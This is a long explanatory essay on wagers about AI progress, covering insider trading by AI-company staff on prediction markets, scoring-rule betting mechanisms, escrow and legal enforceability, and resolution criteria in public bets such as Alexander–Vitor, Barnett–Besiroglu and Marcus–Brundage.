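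A contract on an AI release probably fits the definition better than one on a football match or a popular singer, because investors care about when a large company launches its next model. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing* (2026) describes a suit filed in October 2026, in which a shareholder accuses Google's parent company of misleading investors about a launch date. The court has not tested the claims, but a shareholder could plausibly use a contract on the launch date as a hedge.

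Even if the contracts turn out not to be swaps, prosecutors still have the wire fraud charge, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, compared with 10 for the commodities charges. The appeals court has said that a company's confidential information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company, so prosecutors stress that Google's search rankings bring it visitors and publicity. An unreleased model's test scores or launch date would seem to meet this requirement fairly easily.

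### An open bet with a critic

Neither prosecution concerns a private bet between two people who know each other's names. A developer who bets openly with a critic isn't using a pseudonym, but his duty is to his employer, so telling the critic who he is doesn't give him permission to use the company's secrets. He also may not share them with her to make the bet fairer.

An employee of an AI company is safest betting on a subject where he has no useful inside information. Sanders' bet on economic growth by 2043 is a good example. A bet on whether OpenAI will release a model by June would be a bad one for an OpenAI employee, even if he formed his opinion from public sources, because he would struggle to show that he had ignored what he saw at work.

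If the subject is closer to the employee's job, he should ask for his employer's written consent before agreeing to the bet. Misappropriation depends on deceiving the source of the information, so consent given with full knowledge of the bet removes much of the basis for the charge. Consent does not settle whether the bet is legal under state gambling law or fair to the critic.

Employers have reasons to forbid these bets. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, the CFTC can seek to hold a company liable for an employee's violation if the company supervised him inadequately or ignored warning signs. Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) advised companies in April to cover event contracts in their insider-trading and confidentiality policies. For employees, a bet is not necessarily legal because others make similar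 ones. The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says* reported that Van Dyke planned to argue that soldiers often made such trades, but Garnett said other people's conduct was irrelevant unless Van Dyke could at least show that he knew of it and had been told it was legal.

Giving the winnings to charity does not resolve every objection to these bets. OpenAI's rule, as quoted, forbids using confidential information for "personal gain", and an employee could argue that a donation is not a personal gain. But in a statement to CBS News, Google objected to the use of confidential information "to place bets", regardless of who receives the money. An employee who bet on a secret launch date for charity would still be using the employer's information without permission, and the critic would still lose her stake to someone who knew the answer.

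Giving the winnings to charity does make it easier to believe that the employee is betting to defend his opinion. The government describes Van Dyke's conduct as a breach of confidentiality for "personal profit", and that description would fit a donor less well. But neither prosecution tests this point, and an employee would be unwise to rely on it without consent. If his information is no better than the critic's, donating the winnings is a good way to keep money from becoming the main motive. He and the critic can also choose the recipient in advance, so that he cannot send the winnings to an organisation that benefits him.

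### Should the law let insiders trade?

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that insider trading makes market prices more accurate. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an AI gains a new capability trades at 30 cents, and an employee has a test result that justifies a probability of 63%. He can expect to profit by buying below 63 cents, and if he buys enough, the price will rise towards that figure. Everyone who looks at the price then benefits from the test without seeing it. Customers could plan better, and a risk critic might learn that a company expects a dangerous capability it has not announced.

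But the employee's interests only partly match the public's. He earns more if the price stays wrong while he buys, so he will try to trade quietly. Garnett made a similar point about Van Dyke, who had a financial reason to keep the operation secret because publicity would have removed his advantage. Competition between several insiders would push the price up faster.

The known cases show little public benefit. The 13 wallets that traded before the launch of OpenAI's browser could have improved the forecast for only a few hours. Spagnuolo allegedly traded for seven weeks, but it is hard to think of an important decision that depended on knowing Google's most-searched person before December. The case for insider trading is stronger when the information concerns safety and the company would otherwise withhold it for months.

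Other traders pay for the added accuracy. Goldstein and colleagues note that trades on Polymarket's international platform are directly between users, so Spagnuolo's alleged $1.2 million must have come from people who took the other side. If outsiders expect such losses, they may leave because of adverse selection, and insiders would then have nobody to trade with. Congressmen Casten and Lieu argue in a letter that failing to enforce the law "rewards bad actors" and undermines confidence in the markets. Hanson's argument is stronger for a subsidised market, where outsiders bear less of the cost.

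Trades can also reveal secrets to people who should not have them. Garnett cited published reports that foreign adversaries study prediction markets for signs of American military plans. A rival AI company could watch for a sudden rise in the price of a contract predicting an early launch, and the signal would be clearer if the trader were known to be an engineer on the project. Secrecy does harm when it hides a danger, but a market that lets employees reveal the danger also gives them a reason to trade on ordinary commercial secrets.

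An open bet avoids part of the objection, because the critic knows she is betting against an insider and can ask for better odds or refuse. A stranger on Polymarket gets no warning that the other side is an insider. Bans on trading with confidential information seem sensible for public markets on release dates and test scores, but companies could reasonably let employees bet under their own names on questions where staff have little advantage.

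### Control over the outcome

An employee who can change an outcome creates a different problem from one who only knows it. Even the strongest defender of accurate prices should worry about a trader who makes the forecast come true. In *Clase de la Cruz et al* (2026), a federal court refused to dismiss a charge over an alleged scheme in which baseball pitchers rigged their pitches so that bettors could profit. A video editor is in a similar position if people can bet on what someone will say, because he may be able to cut the sentence, although Kalshi accused MrBeast's editor only of having inside information in its announcement.

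Developers partly control their release dates. One Polymarket listing on Gemini 3.0, preserved by Struct, attracted 3,810 traders and about $5 million in volume. It required Google to announce the model and open it to the public. An open waiting list counted but a closed test did not, so a manager choosing between the two could have decided the bet. Another listing on a Gemini release, also preserved by Struct, uses official information from Google as its main source. It excludes placeholder text and labelling errors on Google's website, which at least stops someone from winning by editing a page.

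A large company has little reason to move a launch for the sake of such a market. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1% change in share price is worth $10 billion to shareholders, or 2,000 times the whole $5 million. Missing a promised date can also bring lawsuits like the one against Google's parent.

The incentive for one employee can be much stronger. If he spends $400,000 on a million contracts, at 40 cents each, that a model will miss its June launch, every percentage point he adds to the chance of a delay is worth $10,000 to him. With a $1,000 stake at the same price, he would own 2,500 contracts, and each percentage point would be worth only $25. A low stake therefore protects better against manipulation than against adverse selection.

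Which side an employee bets on also matters. One person can rarely make a model ready early, but he may be able to delay it by finding one more problem to fix, so a bet on delay gives him more opportunity to manipulate the outcome than a bet on an early launch. An employee who bets on an early launch may keep quiet about a fault. Similarly, someone who bets against an AI accident has a reason to disclose one late.

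Tests leave similar choices to the developer. A company may decide which version of a model to submit, how much computing power to give it, how many attempts to allow and whether to publish a disappointing score. An employee who has bet that the model will fail could influence some of these decisions without changing the model. The risk to the critic is smaller if an independent group runs the test under conditions fixed before the bet.

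A bet can be fair even when a bettor can influence the result. Levy and Michie both tried to bring about the results they had bet on, and everyone knew it. A developer who bets that his team will solve a problem can fairly work harder to solve it, but the critic has a legitimate complaint if he wins by changing the test or the announcement.

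## How can two people set the odds and make sure of payment?

After a developer and a critic find a question that neither can rig, they still have to agree on odds, and each has a reason to hide what they believe. Suppose the developer gives the event an 80% chance and the critic gives it 30%. Both expect to gain from a bet at any implied probability between those figures, but the developer wants one close to 30% and the critic wants one close to 80%.

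### Why haggling hides beliefs

One simple method is for the developer to name the odds and the critic to pick a side. If he names his true belief of 80%, she bets against the event and expects to gain 50 cents per dollar of the combined stakes, while he expects to gain nothing. A character in *Even Odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns down this arrangement for that reason. The developer would do better to name a figure just above what he thinks she believes, so the odds would mostly reflect his guess about her belief.

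They could instead both write down a probability and bet at the average. If both are honest, the average is 55%, and each expects to gain $125 on combined stakes of $500. But if he writes 40%, the average falls to 35%, his expected gain rises to $225, and hers falls to $25. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* works through a similar case, in which the honest bettor still expects a profit and so may not notice that the other has taken most of it.

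Both people can misstate their probabilities. If he writes 40% and she writes 60%, they appear to be on the wrong sides of the bet, and they may turn down a bet that suited them both.

### A bet built on a scoring rule

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest, but normally somebody else has to pay them. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, removed the need for an outside payer. Each forecaster receives their own score minus the average score of the others, so the worse forecasters pay the better ones. In that scheme everyone has to accept the same possible loss. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, developing work they first presented in 2008, let each person choose a stake, which is the most that person can lose. For two people with equal stakes,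 the formula is

gain = ½ × stake × (own score − other person's score).

The score here is one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. With forecasts of 80% and 30% and stakes of $1,000 each, the results are:

| Outcome | Developer's score | Critic's score | Developer's gain | Critic's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.96 | 0.51 | +$225 | −$225 |
| Event does not happen | 0.36 | 0.91 | −$275 | +$275 |

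The developer's expected gain is 0.8 × $225 − 0.2 × $275 = $125. The critic's expected gain is 0.7 × $275 − 0.3 × $225, which is also $125.

This is an ordinary bet of $275 against $225. As in the earlier method, its implied probability is 55%, the average of the two forecasts, but the forecasts now also set the size of the bet. The combined stakes are $1,000 times the gap between the forecasts, or $500 here. If the developer moves his forecast towards hers, he gets better odds, but the bet shrinks by enough to outweigh them. If he exaggerates his forecast, he gets a bigger bet at worse odds.

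| Developer reports | Implied probability | Combined stakes | His expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | $300 | $105 |
| 70% | 50% | $400 | $120 |
| 80% (his true belief) | 55% | $500 | $125 |
| 90% | 60% | $600 | $120 |

The general formula shows why honesty is best. If he believes *p* and reports *r*, and she reports *q*, he expects to gain

½ × stake × [(*p* − *q*)² − (*r* − *p*)²].

He can't control the first square. The second is the cost of misreporting, which is zero only when *r* equals *p*. That cost doesn't depend on her forecast, so he doesn't need to guess what she will say.

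*Even Odds* derives the same bet differently. It requires that both people expect the same profit and that neither can gain by lying, then solves for the stakes. A commenter on the post gives an easy way to remember the result: each person pays the other a fixed sum times the square of their own surprise. If the fixed sum is $500 and the event happens, the developer, whose surprise is 0.2, pays $20 and the critic, whose surprise is 0.7, pays $245, so the developer ends up $225 ahead.

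The formula extends to groups, but it can then guarantee one member a profit. Suppose a third person joins with a forecast of 60% and another $1,000. Under the method of Lambert and colleagues, she gains $70 if the event happens and about $3 if it does not. The two extreme forecasters disagree so much that someone between them can profit from both. Later designs remove this guaranteed profit, but two people who just want to test their disagreement can avoid it by keeping the bet to themselves.

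### Small bets and leftover money

The developer in the example put up $1,000 but could lose only $275 of it. Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, think this defeats the purpose of a stake, and some bettors agree. A reader of *Even Odds* introduced the method in a betting thread, and two prominent users refused to use it again because their bet was much smaller than they had expected. He changed the rule so that the sum people named was the largest bet they could end up with, but the method was already unpopular.

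The problem is worst for unlikely events. If one person says 1% and the other says 0.1%, they disagree by a factor of ten, but with $1,000 stakes each expects to gain only 4 cents. This is because the quadratic score depends on the gap in percentage points, which here is only 0.9. Other proper scoring rules give more weight to such differences.

The unused money also lets people get around the rule. Two people who still disagree, and who each have $725 or more left over, can negotiate a second bet. If they expect to do that, they have a reason to misreport in the first one. This is hard to avoid. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no betting method with fixed payouts can rule out profitable side bets while also keeping people honest, needing no outside money and giving everyone a reason to take part.

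Their solution is a lottery for the whole $2,000, in which each person gets one ticket for every dollar they would have received under the ordinary formula. If the event happens, the developer has 1,225 tickets and the critic has 775, and one draw decides who takes everything. The average gains stay the same and the whole stake is at risk. But the critic, who made the worse forecast, would still have a 39% chance of winning $1,000. That makes the lottery a poor choice for a public bet, where people want to see the person who was wrong pay.

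### What if one side learns from the other?

The formula assumes that neither person would change their forecast on learning the other's. Chen and colleagues accept that this is a simplification, but argue that it is closer to how real people behave than assuming everyone updates perfectly. That seems roughly right for public arguments about AI, since the two sides have usually heard each other's views for years. The assumption is much less safe when one person has private information.

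Suppose the developer and critic who shared a prior of 30% make a scoring-rule bet, which he offers only after a favourable test. He reports 63% and she reports 30%. With $1,000 stakes, each expects to gain $55. But 63% is the correct probability given the test, so on average he gains $55 and she loses $55. Both reported honestly under the scoring rule, but it didn't protect her from adverse selection. If she infers from his offer that the test was favourable, she also reports 63% and there is no bet, as the no-trade theorem predicts.

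Lambert and colleagues examine what happens when people share a prior and learn from each other. They have to assume that some people enjoy betting, because otherwise no one in their model would bet. They also find that people can gain by misreporting their forecasts slightly. In their example, someone with no useful information believes the chance is 50% but does best by reporting about 49%. A second bettor joins only when she knows that the event will not happen, so the first person has more money at risk in that case. The distortion shrinks quickly as more people take part, but a bet between a developer and a critic has only two. If the critic may refuse the bet, the developer should report what he would believe after learning that she had accepted.

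Secrecy can also matter because an employee may not want to bet against her own team for fear of offending colleagues or angering managers, as Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016) point out in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*. Under the ordinary formula, her opponent can work out her forecast from the payment. For example, a critic who said 30% and lost $225 knows that the other side said 80%.

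Cummings and colleagues hide the forecasts by adding randomness to the payments, which limits how much changing one person's forecast affects the results others are likely to see. More privacy makes a person's payment depend less on her own accuracy. The payments also balance only on average, so someone has to cover any shortfall. The researchers prove that useful privacy is practically impossible in continuous markets where a program sets the prices, unless the operator accepts unlimited losses. For a bet between two named people, a simpler method is to have a trusted third party collect the forecasts and announce only the stakes, although anyone who knows one forecast can still work out the other.

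### The Moll–MacAskill bet

Benjamin Moll, an economist, and William MacAskill set the odds for the largest recent public bet on AI without a formula. Moll proposed the bet on X on 14 August 2026, MacAskill suggested terms the same day, and they settled the odds in public over the next day. The bet is on whether American output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. In a normal year it grows by about 2%.

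According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the document that sets out the terms, there are really three separate bets, each at 4:1, or an implied probability of 20%:

| Bets on fast growth | Bets against it |
|---|---|
| William MacAskill, $10,000 | Benjamin Moll, $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie, $25,000 | Andrew Ho, $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen, $25,000 | Andrew Ho, $100,000 |

At least one of these people, Samuel Albanie, has worked at a leading AI company. An undated MATS profile, *Samuel Albanie*, describes him as a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. In *45*, an episode of an AI safety podcast, Filan (2025) interviewed him about a DeepMind paper he had co-written on whether AI progress might accelerate. If he was still at DeepMind in August 2026, he and Ted Sanders are two AI company employees who have bet on opposite sides of much the same question.

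Ho may be a second. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) profiled a researcher named Andrew Ho who had left OpenAI in July 2026. He doubted that AI systems would soon be able to improve themselves without limit, because he thought they were poor at choosing which experiments to run. Those opinions fit the bet, but nothing public confirms that he is the Ho who made it. The researcher also held about $700,000 of OpenAI shares that he could not yet sell. For someone in that position, a bet against explosive growth would partly be a hedge, since it pays $50,000 if growth is not explosive, which is when the shares are more likely to do badly.

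Two clauses prevent a win on a technicality. The first measures growth from the previous peak rather than from a year earlier. If output per person fell from 100 to 88 in a recession and then rose to 104 within a year, it would have grown by 18%, but the bet would not pay because output per person would be only 4% above the old peak. The second clause counts only human beings in the population. Without it, if output rose by 20% while official statisticians began to count AI systems equal in number to a tenth of the human population, output per "person" would rise by only 9%, and an economic change as large as MacAskill expected could itself make him lose.

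The sums are in August 2026 dollars and will rise with consumer prices. With inflation of 3% a year, Moll's $40,000 would be about $50,000 by early 2034, when the bet ends unless fast growth settles it sooner. The adjustment protects the winner from inflation but, unlike the stock-market link in Barnett's bet with Sanders, gives no share in economic growth. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay the money to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. The other winners would receive cash.

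A blogger known for calling a bet "a tax on bullshit" wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he did not think either side was bluffing, and that he would side with Moll. But assuming both sides wanted to make money, the agreed odds show only that MacAskill's side put the chance above 20% and Moll's side put it below. MacAskill could believe it is 25% or 60%. A scoring-rule bet would have recorded each person's forecast, but if those forecasts were 40% and 2%, each person would have had to put up about $132,000 to create a bet as large as the $50,000 one between MacAskill and Moll.

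### What escrow costs

The parties rejected escrow, and there is a good financial reason to do so for a bet this long. The bet is an "honor commitment backed by reputation", and nobody has set money aside.

Suppose Moll had to lock up $40,000 for seven and a half years without interest. At a return of 5% a year, the money would otherwise have grown to about $57,700, so escrow would cost him $17,700. He can win only $10,000, or about $12,500 adjusted for inflation of 3% a year. He would therefore lose money even if he were certain to win the bet. To break even on a certain win, he would need MacAskill to stake $17,700 instead of $10,000, which raises the implied probability to 31%. Ho would give up about $88,000 in returns for the chance to win $50,000.

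The cost is much lower for short bets. Over one year, Moll would give up $2,000 for the chance to win $10,000, and someone who thought the event very unlikely might accept that. The cost is also much lower for the side with the smaller stake. MacAskill would lose about $4,400 on his $10,000 over the full period.

Most of the cost disappears if the stakes earn interest. If the escrow account paid 4% and Moll could have earned 5% elsewhere, the difference over seven and a half years would be about $4,000. The holder could also put both stakes in the same stock-market fund and give everything to the winner. This would keep the odds fixed, as in Barnett's bet with Sanders. The bettors would still have to pay someone trustworthy to run the account for seven years, and they could not use the money in an emergency.

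Without escrow, the winner may not get paid. Suppose there is a 25% chance that Moll would fail to pay if he lost, while MacAskill would certainly pay. If MacAskill won, he would then collect $30,000 on average instead of $40,000 on his $10,000 stake, so he would need a 25% chance of winning to break even instead of 20%. Even respectable people may fail to pay. Kozdrowicki's unpaid share was a fifth of Levy's winnings, and a loss of that proportion would raise MacAskill's break-even point to about 24%.

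A partial deposit is a possible compromise. If Moll put $10,000 in escrow and promised the rest, he would give up about $4,400 in returns, and MacAskill would be sure of getting at least as much as he staked if he won. Some people have used payment in advance for bets on human extinction, which moves the risk of default to the person who pays first.

### Honour, Long Bets and programs

People with a public reputation can use it as security at little expense. Moll and MacAskill agreed their terms in public, and either would probably lose more by refusing to pay than he would save. This works less well for people with little public standing, and hardly at all for someone using a pseudonym. It also becomes less reliable over time, because a bettor may retire, fall out with the people who remember the bet, or die and leave heirs who feel no obligation to pay.

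A bettor's ability to pay matters as well as his willingness. Someone who bets against explosive growth but keeps his savings in AI shares would probably be rich if he lost the bet, while someone who relies on a salary might have lost his job to the same boom.

Long Bets, a website run by the Long Now Foundation, takes the stakes from both sides at the start and gives them to a charity the winner has chosen, so the loser cannot refuse to pay. Its first bet is also its best-known one on AI. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who later joined Google, that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges hold written conversations with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Each man staked $10,000. The bet still appears to be open in December 2026, because the deadline is more than three years away and nobody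 is known to have run the test with the two-hour interviews the terms require.

Over 27 years at 5%, $10,000 would grow to about $37,000, so a donor to such a bet should ask how the site invests the money and who keeps the growth. But because the stakes were going to charity anyway, a donor may mind the delay less than an investor would.

Long Bets accepts only even odds, and a critic in the discussion around *Long Bets by Confidence Level* thinks this rule ruins the site for all its purposes. The objection is strong for bets like Moll's. If MacAskill gave explosive growth 35% and Moll gave it 2%, both would want to bet against it at even odds. To bet with each other, they would have to find a later date or a lower threshold that put them on opposite sides of 50%, and that might no longer be the question they cared about. Another complaint in the same discussion is that when someone turns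 down a willing challenger, the site keeps their prediction on display without telling readers about the refusal. The prediction may then look stronger than it is because it seems that nobody has challenged it.

An exchange removes the risk that the loser won't pay by collecting both stakes in advance. When a contract that pays $1 trades at 20 cents, the buyer puts in 20 cents and the seller 80, so the exchange holds the dollar that one of them will win. A regulated exchange such as Kalshi also decides the outcome under its own published rules. The bettors have to trust the company, and they can bet only on contracts it has chosen to list.

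On Polymarket, a program holds the stakes in a digital currency tied to the dollar. It can pay the winners automatically, but someone has to supply the result. Normally a person proposes an answer and puts up a deposit, which they lose if the answer proves wrong. If others dispute the answer, holders of a separate digital token can vote on it. These voters may know little about the question, and some may have bets on it.

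Two people can put their stakes in a shared digital wallet with three keys, one for each bettor and one for an arbiter. Releasing the money takes two of the three keys. If the loser concedes, the arbiter does nothing. If the loser refuses, the arbiter and the winner can release the money together. But the arbiter and one bettor can also cheat the other, so the parties should choose the arbiter before either knows who is likely to win. Moll and MacAskill have put off this choice until a dispute arises.

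### Can the winner go to court?

In the United States, the winner of a private bet usually has little hope of collecting through the courts. The rules vary by state, but many states treat gambling contracts as void. New York's General Obligations Law, which covers bets on any "unknown or contingent event", also lets someone who has handed over a stake sue to get it back, even from the person holding it and even after losing. An escrow agreement there could therefore fail to protect the winner.

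Federal law adds another problem, because the Commodity Exchange Act generally allows people who are not very wealthy investors to make swaps only on a regulated exchange. A contract on American economic output could well count as a swap, so under a literal reading of the Act, a private bet between two ordinary people might be illegal. Regulators seem unlikely to pursue a small, open wager between named people, but if the winner sued for payment, the loser could argue that the bet was illegal.

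British courts also used to refuse to enforce gambling debts, so Levy could not have expected their help when Kozdrowicki failed to pay. Since September 2007, the Gambling Act 2005 has stopped them from refusing to enforce a contract just because it involves gambling. A winner still has to show that the terms were clear, the bet was otherwise lawful and both sides meant to be legally bound.

The last requirement could defeat a claim on terms like Moll's. In *Jones v Vernon's Pools* (1938), an English court rejected a claim by a man who said he had sent in a winning football coupon, because the coupon stated that the arrangement was binding in honour only. A court might read an "honor commitment" the same way. Bettors who want the option of suing in Britain should write that they intend the agreement to be legally binding, and say which country's law applies. Even then, a winner owed $10,000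 could easily spend that much on lawyers, especially if the loser lives abroad.

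## How should the terms say who has won?

Two people can agree on odds and payment and still disagree about who won. Resolution criteria are the written rules that set which outcome counts as a win, the deadline, and who decides. Moll and MacAskill could rely on official growth statistics, but most arguments about AI concern abilities that no statistics office measures. Bettors have tried to measure these abilities with pictures, benchmarks, panels of judges and company accounts.

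### Five pictures

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor that image generators would learn to follow complicated instructions within three years. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user wanted it on the fox. The ability to combine parts correctly is called compositionality. Vitor, a capability sceptic, thought it required a real internal model of the world, while Alexander expected ordinary progress to be enough.

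Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms. On 1 June 2025 Alexander would choose the best image generator and give it five prompts:

- stained glass showing a woman in a library, where the raven perched on her shoulder has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting in which a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
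- a 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would draw ten images for each of five prompts, and it would pass a prompt if at least one image was correct "in every particular". Alexander would win if the model passed at least three prompts. The loser would pay $100, so the implied probability was 50%. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement over the results.

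Alexander claimed victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had asked Google's Imagen model for the cat, the llama and the basketball, replacing people with robots because the model would not draw people. After his readers protested, Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, showed the images to ten of its raters. Nine approved the best cat picture, but the raters split evenly on the llama because the bell looked like a globe. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer or stood in a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange. With one clear pass out of five, Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

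Surge's raters tried again in January 2024 with newer models and passed two prompts, the cat and the farmer. Edwin Chen, the head of Surge, again complained in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that most of the basketballs were more orange than red. The verdict surprised forecasters, who had put the chance of a win in 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction" at 90% in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022). They had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would get.

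The scores were debatable while the models were close to the threshold. Around the end of 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer model four passes, while Alexander gave only three to Imagen 3 pictures from that December. On 1 June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed all five prompts on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, although he accepted the ball as red only after allowing for a yellow tint over the whole picture.

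Allowing ten attempts per prompt made the test easier than it looks. Suppose a model draws each prompt correctly one time in ten. The chance that at least one of ten images is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the chance of passing at least three prompts out of five is 77%. With only one image per prompt, it would be under 1%. By Alexander's own count, Google's Parti model missed a third pass in 2022 because its first correct image for one prompt was the eleventh. Vitor had doubted that image models could understand instructions, which suggests following them reliably, but he accepted a test that a model could pass by following them only occasionally.

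In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that the five prompts had been public for three years and could have entered the training data, and that a company can train a model to fix any known failure. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

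Image models have improved since then. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The model also added a road sign nobody asked for, and Alexander's terms don't settle whether an extra object makes a picture incorrect.

The bettors could have answered Marcus's objection by publishing only the pattern of the prompts, such as a person, an animal and an object in stated positions, and having Gwern write new prompts on the day of the test. This would have made memorised answers much less useful and required almost no extra work.

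### Seven milestones

Benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores, avoid arguments about whether a ball is red. In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu used several of them to bet against fast progress. Barnett, who would later bet on explosive growth against Sanders, was then on the slower side. An online post had put the chance above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied with an offer to bet that no more than one of these events would happen:

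- an AI scores over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam
- a developer trains one model with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or on hardware worth $1 billion
- an AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- an AI solves over 80% of the hardest programming problems in a set called APPS, with one attempt at each
- an AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
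- a robot washes dishes, empties the dishwasher and stacks them at close to human speed
- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500, an implied probability of 50%, that at least two of the events would happen by the start of 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500, an implied probability of 75%, on the same claim with a deadline of 2030.

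Within months, a Google model called Minerva scored over 50% on MATH. Barnett then downloaded the problems and found that many needed only routine calculation. Before that, he had relied on other people's descriptions of the test as very hard and on an earlier top score of 6.9%, which came from a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, and both paid.

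It was not yet clear that they had lost. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, for example, but the bet required over 80% in each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Barnett conceded because he expected to lose and thought a win would probably rest on a technicality. In February 2025, long after both had paid, traders on the play-money site Manifold still gave the pair an 8% chance on the question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Some months later, a forum commenter judged that AI had passed all the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but not the two involving robots and cars.

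In his own review, Barnett found mistakes in nearly every milestone. An incorrect program could pass the APPS tests. He had meant the driving milestone of 100,000 miles to represent human-level safety, but most people drive far more than that in their lives. Spending on training runs was already growing fast enough to reach the threshold if the trend continued. He could have found much of this before making the offer by reading a sample of the questions and extending the trends by a few years.

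A reader also objected to the odds. The post that prompted the offer had claimed only a 30% chance of danger, so someone could agree with it and still refuse a bet that required 50% or 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of dangerous AI, so anyone who thought such AI might be close should consider the milestones much more likely. That was reasonable, but it meant the bet no longer tested the claim he wanted to refute. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because he was risking $500 to win $1,500 and needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average.

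### Ten tasks and a panel

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, Marcus and Brundage tried to bet on general intelligence more directly, agreeing the terms on 30 December 2024. If AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage staked $20,000 of the combined $22,000, so his implied probability of winning is 90.9%. If he puts his chance of winning at 95%, he expects to gain $900, and at 80% he expects to lose $2,400.

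Each man has also pledged to donate his own sum whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. If Brundage wins, he chooses where Marcus's $2,000 goes, and if he loses, Marcus chooses where Brundage's $20,000 goes. If Brundage values each dollar given to Marcus's charity at 50 cents, his possible gain and loss both halve, so he still needs to be 91% confident of winning to break even.

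The tasks vary a lot in how easily anyone could check them.

| Task | What a judge can check | What rests on opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Answers about the plot; invented events | Knowing when to laugh |
| Follow a new novel | Answers about the plot | Reading beyond the literal text |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Invented facts | Whether they are engaging |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Time taken and progress made | Which games are a fair sample |
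| Write legal briefs | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether they are persuasive |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Length and test results | How much testing is enough |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and non-fiction | Amount of human help | Literary quality |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Amount of human help | Dramatic quality |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries | Whether the results hold up | Their importance |
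| Put mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Whether the computer accepts them | Whether the theorem is still the same one |

Brundage loses if AI fails three tasks, so he loses if the judges reject the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. He therefore has to be at least 91% confident that AI will satisfy the judges on one or more of these three tasks, which depend most on taste. A reader commented under the bet that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

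The word "caliber" means that the bet can be settled without waiting for an actual prize. A book written in December 2027 could not win a Pulitzer by the deadline, and Nobel committees often take decades to recognize work. But the judges must then imagine what a prize committee would do. Even a test that seems firmer can be hard to apply. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecast from January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By August the forecaster had decided that the forecast was clearly wrong, but then checked and found the case more ambiguous.

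Marcus and Brundage softened the mathematics task after publishing it. It had covered "arbitrary" proofs from the literature, but many proofs depend on earlier results not yet in computer-checkable form. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Ernest Davis, who had devised the task, discussed a narrower version with him. The AI now has to convert 20 papers from different areas into computer-checkable form, and each paper must rely on results already in the computer libraries or be traceable to them with a limited number of extra pages of reading. The terms leave that limit to be announced. They also require success on all 20 papers, which is severe because a system that succeeds on 95% of papers has only a 36% chance of a perfect score.

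Brundage and Marcus also noted that the 10:1 odds reflect Brundage's confidence and don't imply that Marcus lacks any. They are right. Marcus can expect to gain from the bet if he thinks AI has more than a 9% chance of failing, so readers can infer almost nothing about his forecast from his acceptance.

Marcus conceded more in 2025, when he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded this correct because AI could perhaps do the reading task but not any four. She also quotes Brundage's rough forecast that AI would be "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. Brundage could be right about that and still not win the bet if screenplays and novels were among the exceptions.

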